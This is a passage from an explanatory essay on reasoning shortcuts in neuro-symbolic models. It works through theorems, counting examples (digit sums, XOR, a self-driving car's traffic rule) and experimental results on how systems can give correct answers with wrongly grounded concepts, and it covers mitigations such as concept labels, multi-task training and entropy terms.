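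Other results are weaker. In one study that compared language models with recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories, the average correlations were below 0.1. Ramidi and Scharp still think the evidence as a whole is too consistent to be a coincidence.

It is less consistent with the game-playing agents, which drifted away from the structure of their input, or with the colour populations, which settled on different categories. An argument by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola may explain the difference. They argue that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. For example, an agent that only has to tell two pictures apart can use almost any representation, while a model that has to predict text on every subject has far fewer to choose from. If this explanation is right, broad training makes human-like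 concepts more likely, but a system trained for a narrow job may still form concepts unlike ours.

Huh and colleagues go further with the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of observation, such as an image or a description, preserves all the information about the event behind it. Ramidi and Scharp object that much text and many images don't record events at all. "Dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English as its counterpart has in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, even though there are no dragons for this shared structure to represent.

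In a related proposal, Anders Søgaard suggested that a system could ground its words by matching their vectors to those of a vision model. The philosopher Sven Eichholtz objects in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A detector with a single state for red lights has no internal structure to compare, yet the theories of content discussed earlier allow that state to be about red lights. Structure can also match the wrong things, for example when a model represents the three colours of a traffic signal with red and green equally far from amber. Swapping red and green would leave every distance the same, so the distances don't determine which state is about the light that means stop.

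Adding more concepts would help break this tie. If the model also represented blood and grass, red would be closer to blood and green to grass. Roads and Love found that matching does get easier as the number of concepts grows. But a perfect match would only pair the model's word for red with a state in a vision network, and someone would still have to establish what that state responds to. If the network's makers had trained it on photographs in which every red light was at a junction, the state might respond to junctions as well.

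## Why correct answers do not fix what a concept means

Agents don't reliably learn our concepts by themselves, so designers might try to impose them with a rule. They could give the car its traffic rule and train it until it stops and goes correctly on every image, hoping that this forces `red_light` and `pedestrian` to respond to the right things. Marconato and colleagues bring together the theorems on when this works, which depends heavily on the rule. Learning to add handwritten digits can determine the meaning of every digit, but learning to drive by the traffic rule leaves the meanings of the car's concepts almost completely undetermined.

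### The map from true concepts to learned ones

In the formal model, every image *x* has true concept values *g*, such as "red light, no pedestrian", which are not included in the training data. The concept extractor *f* assigns a probability to each possible combination of learned values *c*, and the inference layer β applies the designers' rule to *c*.

The extractor is hard to study directly because it works on pixels. Marconato and colleagues therefore study a map α from true concepts to learned ones:

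α(*g*) = the average of *f*(*x*) over all images *x* whose true concept values are *g*.

For the intended extractor, α is the identity, which means that α(*g*) = *g* for every combination. The faulty car has a different map:

| True values | Learned values | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | `red_light` only | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | `red_light` only | Stop |
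| Both | `red_light` only | Stop |

In the last two rows, the concepts are wrong but every action is correct. A *reasoning shortcut* is a map α other than the identity that gives the right answer for every combination of true concepts in the training data. In symbols, β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for each such *g*.

The car's map is *deterministic*, because it sends each true combination to exactly one learned combination. If the extractor switched on `red_light` for half the images of pedestrians and `pedestrian` for the other half, α would contain a 50:50 mixture instead. There are only finitely many deterministic maps, so engineers can count the shortcuts in a task before they train anything:

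number of deterministic shortcuts = (number of deterministic maps α with β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in training) − 1.

Subtracting 1 removes the identity. (Marconato and colleagues write that a task has shortcuts when this number is greater than 1, but they have already subtracted the identity, so a single one is enough.)

The number of deterministic shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data and the maps the extractor can represent. Switching to a different reasoning method, such as from probabilistic to fuzzy logic, won't remove any of them, because every faithful implementation of the rule gives the same answer once the concept values are definite.

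### Counting the shortcuts in a sum

In the standard MNIST-Add test, a system receives two images of handwritten digits and has to output their sum. It has the rules of addition built in but gets no labels for the individual images.

Suppose the whole training set is 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one extractor reads each image separately. It can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if it reads the 5 as the digit that makes the sum 9, which gives 10 possibilities. It can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5 if it reads the 2 as the digit that makes the sum 5, which gives 6 possibilities. So 10 × 6 = 60 ways of reading the four digits get both sums right, but 59 of them misread at least one digit. For example, the extractor could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

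The other six digits never appear in training, so the system could read each of them as any of the ten digits. Marconato and colleagues also count a map as a shortcut if it goes wrong only on combinations missing from training. Counting all ten digits would therefore multiply the 60 by a million.

Two more sums are enough to fix how the extractor reads the original four digits. Given 5 + 5 = 10, it has to read 5 as 5. Then 4 + 5 = 9 forces it to read 4 correctly, 5 + 3 = 8 does the same for 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 does it for 2. If the training set contains every pair from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, the extractor can only get all the sums right by reading every digit correctly. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the reading of 0, and 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on fix the rest.

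This success depends on reading each image separately. An extractor that looked at both images together could replace any pair of digits with another pair that has the same sum. For instance, it might always report the two digits in reverse order. Ten pairs add up to 9, and the extractor could map each of them to any of the ten. Over all the sums, about 5 × 10<sup>78</sup> maps would answer every question correctly.

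### Rules that leave shortcuts however complete the data

Other rules leave shortcuts even when the training data contain every combination. Suppose each image shows two binary digits and the answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A map can send each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, which makes 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 maps. To keep the answers right, a map must send 00 and 11 to pairs that match, and 01 and 10 to pairs that differ. Each pair then has two options, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 maps are consistent with the data. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts.

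Reading each bit separately reduces the 15 shortcuts to one, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A system that does this would still answer every XOR question correctly, because flipping both bits never changes whether they match. No further XOR data can therefore eliminate this shortcut.

In general, if *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a map can send each of them to any of the *M*, which multiplies the number of consistent maps by *M*<sup>*M*</sup>. In the XOR example, two combinations lead to each of the two answers, so there are 2<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> = 16 consistent maps.

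Marconato and colleagues also discuss a slightly stricter driving rule, which lets the car go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Three yes-or-no concepts give 8 combinations, of which one means "go" and 7 mean "stop". Even if the training images cover all 8, 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 maps give the right action every time, and only one is the intended map.

Many of the rest are bizarre. One maps a lone red light to a green light with a pedestrian, and a network might be very unlikely to learn it. The count treats all maps alike, so it doesn't estimate how likely a network is to learn an unintended one. But it means that the correct actions alone do not favor the intended map over the other 823,542.

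### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

More examples usually improve a learned system because a wrong hypothesis eventually gives a wrong answer, and training then corrects it. But a reasoning shortcut never gives a wrong answer on the kinds of scene it was trained on. Given a million more images of pedestrians, the system would still stop correctly every time, so training would leave the faulty `red_light` unchanged. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reserves the term "reasoning shortcut" for faults that better optimisation and more examples cannot be expected to remove.

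The extra sums helped in the digit example because they gave the extractor new combinations. More images of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, even in thousands of people's handwriting, would not have ruled out any of the 60 readings. The driving data can already contain all eight combinations, so there are no new ones to add. Designers would have to change something else, such as the labels, the rule or the structure of the extractor.

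### What the theorems rule out

The simplest theorem gives a condition under which perfect answers fail to determine the extractor. Suppose β gives the same answer for two different concept descriptions *p* and *p*′, and the intended extractor *f*\* gives the description *p* for some images. We can build another extractor that gives *p*′ for those images and agrees with *f*\* everywhere else. Both extractors lead to the same answers, so we cannot tell them apart even with unlimited data. The intended extractor is therefore not *identifiable*.

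The proof assumes that the network can represent any function from images to concept values. The theorem therefore did not apply to the addition task, where the extractor had to read each digit separately. Different pairs of digits can have the same sum, such as 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, but this extractor could not turn 4 and 5 into 3 and 6 without getting another sum wrong, so the full set of sums left only one possible map from digits to concept values.

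Yang and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 about the size of the errors. They start by asking how much each answer reveals about the concepts. The *knowledge complexity* of a task is the average number of concept combinations that the answers in the data rule out:

KC = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) × (number of combinations *c* that are incompatible with answer *y*).

Under the stricter driving rule, "go" rules out 7 of the 8 combinations and "stop" rules out only 1. If half the training images call for each action, KC = ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4. KC reaches its maximum of 7 only if every answer leaves exactly one combination. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever KC is below this maximum, some extractor has zero error on the answers and an unbounded error on the concepts.

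The unbounded error in the theorem doesn't imply that most of the concepts are wrong. The theorem measures error by −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the system gave to the truth, and this grows without limit as *P* approaches zero. A system that was completely certain of the wrong concepts in one scene out of a thousand would therefore have an infinite average error. However, the double flip shows that all of the concepts can be wrong.

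### When correct answers are enough

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers both given and learned rules. It implies that a system with a given rule has learned the intended concepts if it fits the data perfectly, the task has no deterministic shortcuts, and the inference layer satisfies a condition called *extremality*.

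Extremality is about systems that divide their probability between concept combinations. Take two combinations *c* and *c*′ that lead to different answers, and mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ, where 0 < λ < 1. The condition is that

max<sub>*y*</sub> β(λ*c* + (1 − λ)*c*′)<sub>*y*</sub> < max(max<sub>*y*</sub> β(*c*)<sub>*y*</sub>, max<sub>*y*</sub> β(*c*′)<sub>*y*</sub>),

where β(·)<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability of answer *y*. In words, the system cannot be as sure of any answer after mixing the two combinations as it would be after choosing the better one. If an adding system gives 50% to the digits 0 and 1 and 50% to 0 and 2, it gives 50% each to the sums 1 and 2. With either pair alone, it would be certain.

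Without this condition, a system might spread its probability over conflicting concepts and still give the right answer with certainty. A count of deterministic maps would not include this shortcut.

The theorem is easiest to understand for systems that reason with probabilities, which satisfy extremality. Such a system can be certain of the right answer only if it gives all its probability to combinations that lead to that answer. If a wrong combination received any of this probability, a map that always chose that combination would also get the answer right, so that map would be a deterministic shortcut. Without deterministic shortcuts, all the probability must therefore go to the true combination. This holds for individual images, not just on average, because probabilities can average 100% only if practically all of them are 100%. Some, but not all, systems based on fuzzy logic also satisfy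 extremality.

The theorem requires a perfect fit to unlimited data. For finite data, Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved a bound in 2023 for systems that apply one extractor separately to each of *k* independent inputs. Their condition on the rule is easy to check. When all *k* inputs have the same concept value, different values must lead to different answers. Addition of two digits meets this condition because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different, but XOR does not because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

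Repeated values matter because mistakes on different digits can cancel out. A system that reads every 4 as 3 and every 5 as 6 still gets 9 for 4 + 5, but it gets 6 instead of 8 for 4 + 4.

For a rule that passes the check, once the answer error is small, the concept error is at most roughly proportional to its *k*th root, where *k* is the number of inputs each answer depends on. With two digits and a proportionality constant of 1, a system that got 1 sum in 10,000 wrong could misread up to 1 digit in 100. The number of examples needed to get the concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε<sup>*k*</sup>, so the guarantee requires many more examples when *k* is large. If the rule fails the check, a system can misread every concept and still get all the answers right.

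Some concepts may still be harder to learn than others when there are no shortcuts. Tsamoura and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a task in which the answer is the larger of two digits. When the digits are random, the answer is 9 for 19 pairs in every 100 but 0 for only one. The system therefore trains on far fewer pairs whose answer identifies 0, and tends to learn 9 better. Designers who see a low average error could overlook a digit that the system often misreads.

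### What the theorems assume

The positive results are proofs in the strict sense of the first section, so they hold only if their assumptions do:

- The true concept values are enough to determine the correct answer, and the designers' rule is the one that produced the answers in the data.
- Each image determines its true concept values without ambiguity.
- Each combination of concept values leads to exactly one answer.
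- The learned concepts have the same set of possible values as the true ones.

The negative results need fewer assumptions. The theorem on identifiability and the one by Yang and colleagues require only the first assumption and a sufficiently flexible extractor. It is therefore easier to prove that a rule does not fix what the concepts mean than to prove that it does.

The second assumption is that true concept values exist and that the image contains enough information to recover them. Marconato and colleagues think this holds for both the digits and their driving benchmark. It seems reasonable for a clear photograph of a junction, but less so for driving in general. Thick fog can hide the true value from the camera. For the lorry carrying a lit traffic signal, there may be no true value, and so no fact about whether *f* matches it.

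The first assumption can also fail, and training may then push the car towards the wrong concepts. Suppose the drivers who produced the training data also stopped for fallen trees. The car has no symbol for a tree, and its rule lets it stop only if `red_light` or `pedestrian` is on. To fit the data, the network has to switch on one of these symbols when there is a tree in the road. A network with the intended concepts would fit the data worse than one that classifies fallen trees as red lights or pedestrians.

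Researchers have not yet worked out what happens when the learned and true concepts have different sets of values. Marconato and colleagues expect this mismatch to create more shortcuts.

### Systems that also learn the rules

The car's designers know the traffic rule, but for other tasks often nobody has written down a suitable rule, so the system has to learn one along with the concepts. Engineers often choose such systems because people can inspect the concepts behind each answer.

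The learned concepts start out without names, so Bortolotti and colleagues allow for renaming. They say a system has the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones after a relabelling, and its rule matches the true rule once the relabelling is undone. A system that internally swaps 4 and 7 still has the intended semantics if its rule for adding makes the same swap. A person with some labelled examples could work out which concept is which. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pair of learned concepts and rules that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics.

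In their main example, MNIST-SumParity, the system has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd. Even with the correct rule, it only needs to distinguish odd digits from even ones, so it could read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0 and never make a mistake. If the same extractor reads both images and the training set contains all pairs, each even digit can be read as any of the five even digits, and each odd digit as any of the five odd ones. The system can also swap odd and even throughout, which gives 2 × 5<sup>10</sup> = 19,531,250 ways to map the digits that are consistent with the correct answers. If the task were to give the sum itself, there would be only one.

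If the system has to learn the rule as well, it can get both parts wrong. Suppose the training set contains pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. The system could learn to read odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second from the first, which gives the correct answers of 0, 0 and 1. But when an even digit comes before an odd one, it gets 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't a possible answer.

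Bortolotti and colleagues extended the counting formula to pairs of concept maps and rules. They proved that if the count is zero, a system that fits the data perfectly and satisfies extremality has the intended semantics. But when the rule can vary, there can be far more shortcuts to eliminate.

They also trained several systems to test whether shortcuts occur in practice. All of the systems read each digit separately. The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

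| System | Rule | Sum: answers | Sum: digits | Parity: answers | Parity: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck network | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

On the task without shortcuts, these systems learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly without any digit labels. On the parity task, they gave mostly correct answers but recognised the digits badly. Deep Symbolic Learning used only about two of its ten concept values, as we would expect if it had learned to tell odd from even.

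The images are the same in both tasks, so the difficulty of reading handwriting can't explain the difference. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the result partly to *simplicity bias*, networks' tendency to learn the simplest solution that fits. Shortcuts often merge concepts, and two categories are simpler to learn than ten. This bias answers the objection that a network would be unlikely to find a shortcut among so many possible maps, at least when the shortcut is simpler than the correct solution. It is less clear that the faulty car's concepts are simpler to learn than the correct ones.

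In another experiment, a concept bottleneck network trained on the incomplete set of pairs that allows the subtraction shortcut scored 0.99 on new images of the same kinds of pair, but only 0.01 when an even digit came before an odd one. Guessing would have scored much higher, so the network seems to have learned the wrong rule.

### Learning with no answers at all

Training a network to find structure in images without any answers also leaves the concepts open, unless designers make further assumptions. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for data that come from several independent factors, such as the position and brightness of an object. For any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets thoroughly mix the original ones together but have exactly the same statistical distribution. A model built on a mixed set can produce the same images with the same frequencies,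 so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to identify the original set.

The theorem concerns factors that vary continuously, but two yes-or-no concepts are enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose each image of a town has a 50% chance of containing a red light and, independently, a 50% chance of containing a pedestrian. We could describe every image by these two facts, or by whether it contains a red light and whether it contains *exactly one* of the two. The facts in the second description also each have a 50% chance of being true and are independent, and together they determine whether there is a pedestrian. The frequencies in the data therefore don't favour "pedestrian" over "exactly one of a red light and a pedestrian".

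Unlike in this town, pedestrians on real streets have a characteristic shape, and the structure of a vision network makes some features easier to learn than others. Locatello and colleagues claimed only that the success of unlabelled learning must depend on assumptions built into the model or true of the data, not that such learning always fails. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

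Later researchers found that a network can recover the original factors under certain conditions, for example when it is given several views of the same scene. According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody has yet investigated how these results could help address reasoning shortcuts.

### How a shortcut fails when the rule changes

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answers under a particular rule. Although β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*), a new rule β′ may give β′(α(*g*)) ≠ β′(*g*).

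*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives the example of a system trained only on 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. The system can get both sums right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. If it is then used for multiplication, it reads 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and answers 1 instead of 0.

The autonomous ambulance, which in an emergency may ignore red lights but must still stop for pedestrians, fails in the same way. The car's original rule let the extractor confuse the two in either direction, so suppose that one version switches on only `red_light` for both, and another switches on only `pedestrian` for both. On the road as a car, the two versions behave identically. In an emergency they don't:

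| Scene in an emergency | Correct action | `red_light` covers both | `pedestrian` covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Go | Stop |

One ambulance drives at people, and the other waits at red lights while the patient gets worse. Both extractors got perfect scores in the same training, and the designers could not have told which one they had from the number of shortcuts in the original task.

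How much harm the shortcut does depends on which later rule distinguishes the concepts it merged or swapped. Marconato and colleagues describe a simulated agent that has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes to a door. The agent can swap its symbols for the pickaxe and the gem and still complete the task, because it must reach both and the order doesn't matter. If a later task requires the pickaxe first, an agent with swapped symbols will go to the gem instead.

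Designers who know every rule that will use a concept can check which shortcuts matter and may leave the rest in place. A car that never has to tell a stop sign from a red light can safely confuse them. But people often build a concept extractor to reuse it, and the person who writes the next rule will probably assume `red_light` means what its name suggests.

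## Ways to make an agent learn the intended concept

If the next designer is to rely on the name `red_light`, the original designers have to rule out the shortcuts before they pass the network on. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* traces the number of shortcuts to four things that designers can change: the functions the network can learn, the training data, the rule, and the training objective. Each change removes some wrong maps but leaves others. The most effective methods usually need people to supply more information about the concepts.

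### Reading each object separately

In the two-bit XOR task, reading each bit separately cuts the shortcuts from 15 to one, the double flip.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* measured this effect on a three-bit XOR task and on adding digits. For each of three neuro-symbolic systems, the researchers trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly. Without separate reading, every XOR model had learned a shortcut, as had between 83% and 100% of the addition models. With separate reading, none had. (Three bits leave no equivalent of the double flip, because a network that flips all three also flips the answer.)

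This restriction has few drawbacks, but it requires objects that the designers can separate. The digits come as separate images. In a street scene, someone has to draw a box around each object, or a detector has to find them, and the detector's mistakes then affect the concepts. The network can also misname what is in a box even when it reads each box separately. It could switch on `red_light` for a box with a pedestrian in it, just as the systems in the parity task read each digit separately and still merged most of them.

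### Labelling some of the concepts

A network trained only on the XOR of paired images of 0s and 1s can swap the two digits and still get every answer right. Labeling one training image can rule out this double flip. The network gets a pair's XOR right only if it reads both images correctly or misreads both. If the label makes it read one image correctly, it must also read correctly every image paired with that one, every image paired with those, and so on. If the training pairs link all the images together, only the intended reading is left. But if the label is wrong, the same chain forces the network to misread every image.

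Without separate reading, the label settles only one of the four combinations of bits, which cuts the 16 consistent maps to 8. The designers would also need a label for each of the other three combinations.

*Concept supervision* trains the agent on examples labelled with the concepts themselves. How much it helps depends on which concepts people label. Under the simple driving rule, where the car stops for a pedestrian or a red light, three combinations lead to "stop", so 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 maps give the right actions. If people label `pedestrian` in all three combinations, 4 maps remain. These always get pedestrians right and differ only in the value they give `red_light` when a pedestrian is present, so none of them would make the ambulance drive at anyone. Marconato and colleagues likewise suggest supervising the concepts that a later task most needs to distinguish.

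Labeling only some combinations of concept values gives weaker protection, because a flexible network can fit all the labels and still get the unlabeled combinations wrong. A system with 21 yes-or-no concepts has over two million combinations.

BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes, has 21 such concepts and four actions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives these F1 scores, out of 100, for DeepProbLog, a system that applies its rules with probabilities:

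| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions and concept labels, with an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

An engineer who chose the system with the best action score would get much worse concepts than the best available. The concept labels helped considerably but didn't solve the problem. For left turns, annotators often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present, and the network learned to do the same. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on concepts, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the labels or the difficulty of the scenes rather than from shortcuts.

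*Prototypes* need fewer labels. In the version by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), which Marconato and colleagues describe, a network turns each image into a vector, and a concept's prototype is the average vector of a few labelled examples. The closer a new image's vector is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that concept. If the images of each concept form a cluster well separated from the others, one labelled example per concept removes as many deterministic shortcuts as full supervision. This assumption is reasonable for digits, but pedestrians vary much more, and an image of someone in a wheelchair may end up in the wrong cluster. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor full supervision removed all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

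### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues describe a network with two parts. The first predicts labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and the second learns to predict the answer, such as the species, from those concepts alone. A person can then correct a mistaken concept and see how the answer changes.

But the concept outputs can carry information beyond their labels, a problem called *leakage*. A network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the part that predicts the answer can use small differences in these numbers. Suppose `red_light` is 0.03 on an empty road and 0.07 when a cyclist is present. Both values mean "no red light", yet the part that predicts the answer could use the difference to brake for cyclists.

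In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a network's concept outputs can carry information beyond the intended concepts. They trained a network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used those two outputs to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Neither concept applies to a 7 or an 8, so the outputs should have been useless, but the predictions were well above chance.

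Leakage doesn't necessarily make a concept's extension wrong. If designers count `red_light` as on above 0.5, it might be right about every image in the example above. The explanation is still faulty, because the car brakes for a cyclist and none of the active concepts explains why. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 prevents most leakage, but it can make the answers worse when the labelled concepts leave out something the task needs. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues added a separate channel for the missing information, so that training puts less pressure on the network to encode it in the concepts. Enrico Parisini and colleagues (2025) proposed separate measures for how much a concept reveals about the answer beyond what its label does, and how much it reveals about other concepts.

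In the 2021 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found that the pixels influencing a model's prediction of a concept often didn't correspond to the part of the image the concept was about. Naveen Raman and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2023. A model that relies on a concept's surroundings can match the labels perfectly in training but make mistakes when those surroundings change.

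Correct concepts also don't guarantee a correct rule when the system learns the rule too. Bortolotti and colleagues returned to the parity task whose training set never shows an even digit before an odd one. A bottleneck network trained with labels for all the concepts scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of pair but 0.40 on the missing kind. Its score on the missing kind rose to 0.97 when the researchers also trained its rule directly on the true concepts and answers. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, similarly report that systems trained to solve visual logic puzzles did much worse when the test required new entities, new relations or longer chains of inference. The systems did better when they also learned an explicit procedure for reasoning in steps.

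### Labels from foundation models

Since labels are expensive, researchers have begun to get them from *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data. A designer can use a model that takes images and text to label a million photographs by whether they contain a red light, then train a small extractor on those labels.

Marconato and colleagues expect this to work for some concepts, because a model that has matched huge numbers of images with captions has probably had to distinguish basic colours and shapes. They also warn that the labels can be very noisy. Nicola Debole and colleagues (2025) found that such labels could differ considerably from expert annotations, depending on the task. Antonia Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble with visual concepts as simple as a spiral. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

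Systematic labelling mistakes are a more serious problem than random ones. If a labeller gets one image in ten wrong at random, most labels for any kind of scene are still right, and a network trained on enough of them can learn the majority answer. But if the labeller consistently counts brake lights as red lights, the network will learn to do the same. It then acquires the foundation model's concept, which derives from how people caption photographs. Someone can correctly caption a picture of a traffic jam "red lights in the rain" and mean brake lights, whereas the car's designers mean traffic signals.

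A more careful prompt, such as "a traffic signal facing the camera with its red lamp lit", would come closer to the intended concept. The designers still couldn't tell from the prompt whether the model follows the description, and asking the same model to check the labels would repeat its errors. They still need some labels from people who know the intended concept.

A model may also invent the symbols itself. Marconato and colleagues discuss a study in which Stein and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to produce concepts and a program that uses them to solve a task. Some programs gave accurate answers from poorly grounded symbols, much as the faulty car does.

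### Editing the rule and adding tasks

Designers can also make the rule more specific. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving rule that `red_light` and `green_light` can't both be on. If the network has recognised the green light in a scene with a pedestrian, it then can't switch on `red_light` for the pedestrian.

Requiring that `red_light` and `green_light` never both be on still leaves many shortcuts. Under the stricter rule, where the car needs a green light to go, this constraint leaves 5 combinations that lead to "stop". If red and green lights never appear together in the data, the number of consistent maps falls from 823,543 to 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125. In one of the remaining shortcuts, the network switches `green_light` off and `red_light` on whenever it sees a pedestrian, which satisfies the constraint and still makes the car stop.

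*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which suggests a quick check of whether swapping two concepts in a rule changes any of its answers. If it doesn't, training on those answers can't distinguish the concepts. "Stop for a pedestrian or a red light" fails this check, while the ambulance's emergency rule passes. Passing is necessary to rule out shortcuts but not sufficient, because more complicated reassignments of the concepts may still fit the answers.

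Some rules leave no room for editing. Nobody can add a constraint to addition without turning it into something else. But designers can train the same concepts on several tasks at once, and a wrong map then has to give the right answers in all of them. Take the training set with only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, where 60 readings of the four digits give the correct sums:

| Answers the system must get right | Readings that fit |
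|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The sum and product together leave four possible readings, not just the intended one as Marconato and colleagues say, because a system can swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both, and still get the sum and product right. Adding the comparison rules out the swaps.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports an experiment with three pairs of digits in which DeepProbLog scored 0.0 out of 100 on the digits when it learned only sums. When it learned only products, it scored 37.6 on the digits, even though its answers were perfect. When it learned both tasks together, it scored 99.8 on the digits and 100.0 on the answers.

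Training on a second task requires a second set of answers, and the task has to distinguish the cases that the intended concept distinguishes. The ambulance rule would be a good addition to the car's training, because in an emergency the correct action depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. Training on both rules leaves 4 of the 27 maps, the same 4 that remain after people label every pedestrian, because the emergency data are in effect pedestrian labels.

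### Reconstruction, contrastive and entropy terms

Changing the training objective has the advantage of needing no further labels. A *reconstruction* term trains the network to rebuild the input from its concepts and extra variables for style, such as handwriting. If the network classifies both 2s and 3s as 2, the concept doesn't specify which digit to rebuild. The term therefore rules out mappings that merge concepts, provided the style variables don't store the missing information.

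Requiring the network to reconstruct its input doesn't rule out swaps. For a network that reads both XOR bits together, reconstruction reduces the 15 shortcuts to 3, including the double flip. Under the stricter driving rule, it reduces the number of maps from 823,543 to 5,040 (7!). Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, because the network would have to redraw everything in view.

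Swapped digit names are easier to repair than merged digits. A person with one labelled image of each digit can correct swapped names after training, but renaming can't separate two digits that the network has merged.

*Contrastive* learning also discourages mergers. The network learns to assign the same concepts to two altered versions of an image, perhaps slightly shifted or rotated, and different concepts to different images. This is easier to train than reconstruction, but there is no proof that it prevents mergers. The alterations also have to preserve the concept; for example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

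An *entropy* term encourages the network to use all its concept values equally often. This helps keep it from merging concepts with little effort, but the true concepts may not be equally common. If one street image in twenty contains a red light, the term pushes the network to turn `red_light` on far too often.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* compares these terms on an addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. Systems can get the sums right by exchanging even digits for odd ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for DeepProbLog and for Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which use fuzzy logic:

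| Added to training | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | LTN: sums | LTN: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

No single addition was enough, but labels and entropy together worked well for both systems. They worked much less well for a third system, trained with the Semantic Loss method, which stayed below 50 on the digits with the same combinations. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already discussed limits of reconstruction and concept supervision.

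The terms helped even less when systems also had to learn the rule. In parity experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, concept labels improved concept accuracy, but adding all three unsupervised terms did not improve it further. Contrastive learning reduced merging, so the systems used more of their ten values, but those values did not match the ten digits any better.

### What identifiability without labels requires

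Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover the factors behind a set of data, and the causal relations between them, from the data themselves. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies when the data are a single unlabelled collection. The positive results add information about how the data vary:

- Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) assume that each observation comes with an extra variable, such as its time or place, and that the factors are independent once that variable is known. The factors' distributions must also change enough as it changes. If each factor follows a bell curve whose centre and width both vary, *n* factors require at least 2*n* + 1 suitably different settings.
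- In another paper from 2020, Locatello and colleagues use pairs of observations between which only some of the factors change. Knowing how many changed can be enough, even without knowing which.
- Chandler Squires and colleagues (2023) use interventions, in which something outside the system changes a factor directly. When all the relations are linear, one intervention on each factor is enough, and in the worst case designers need that many.

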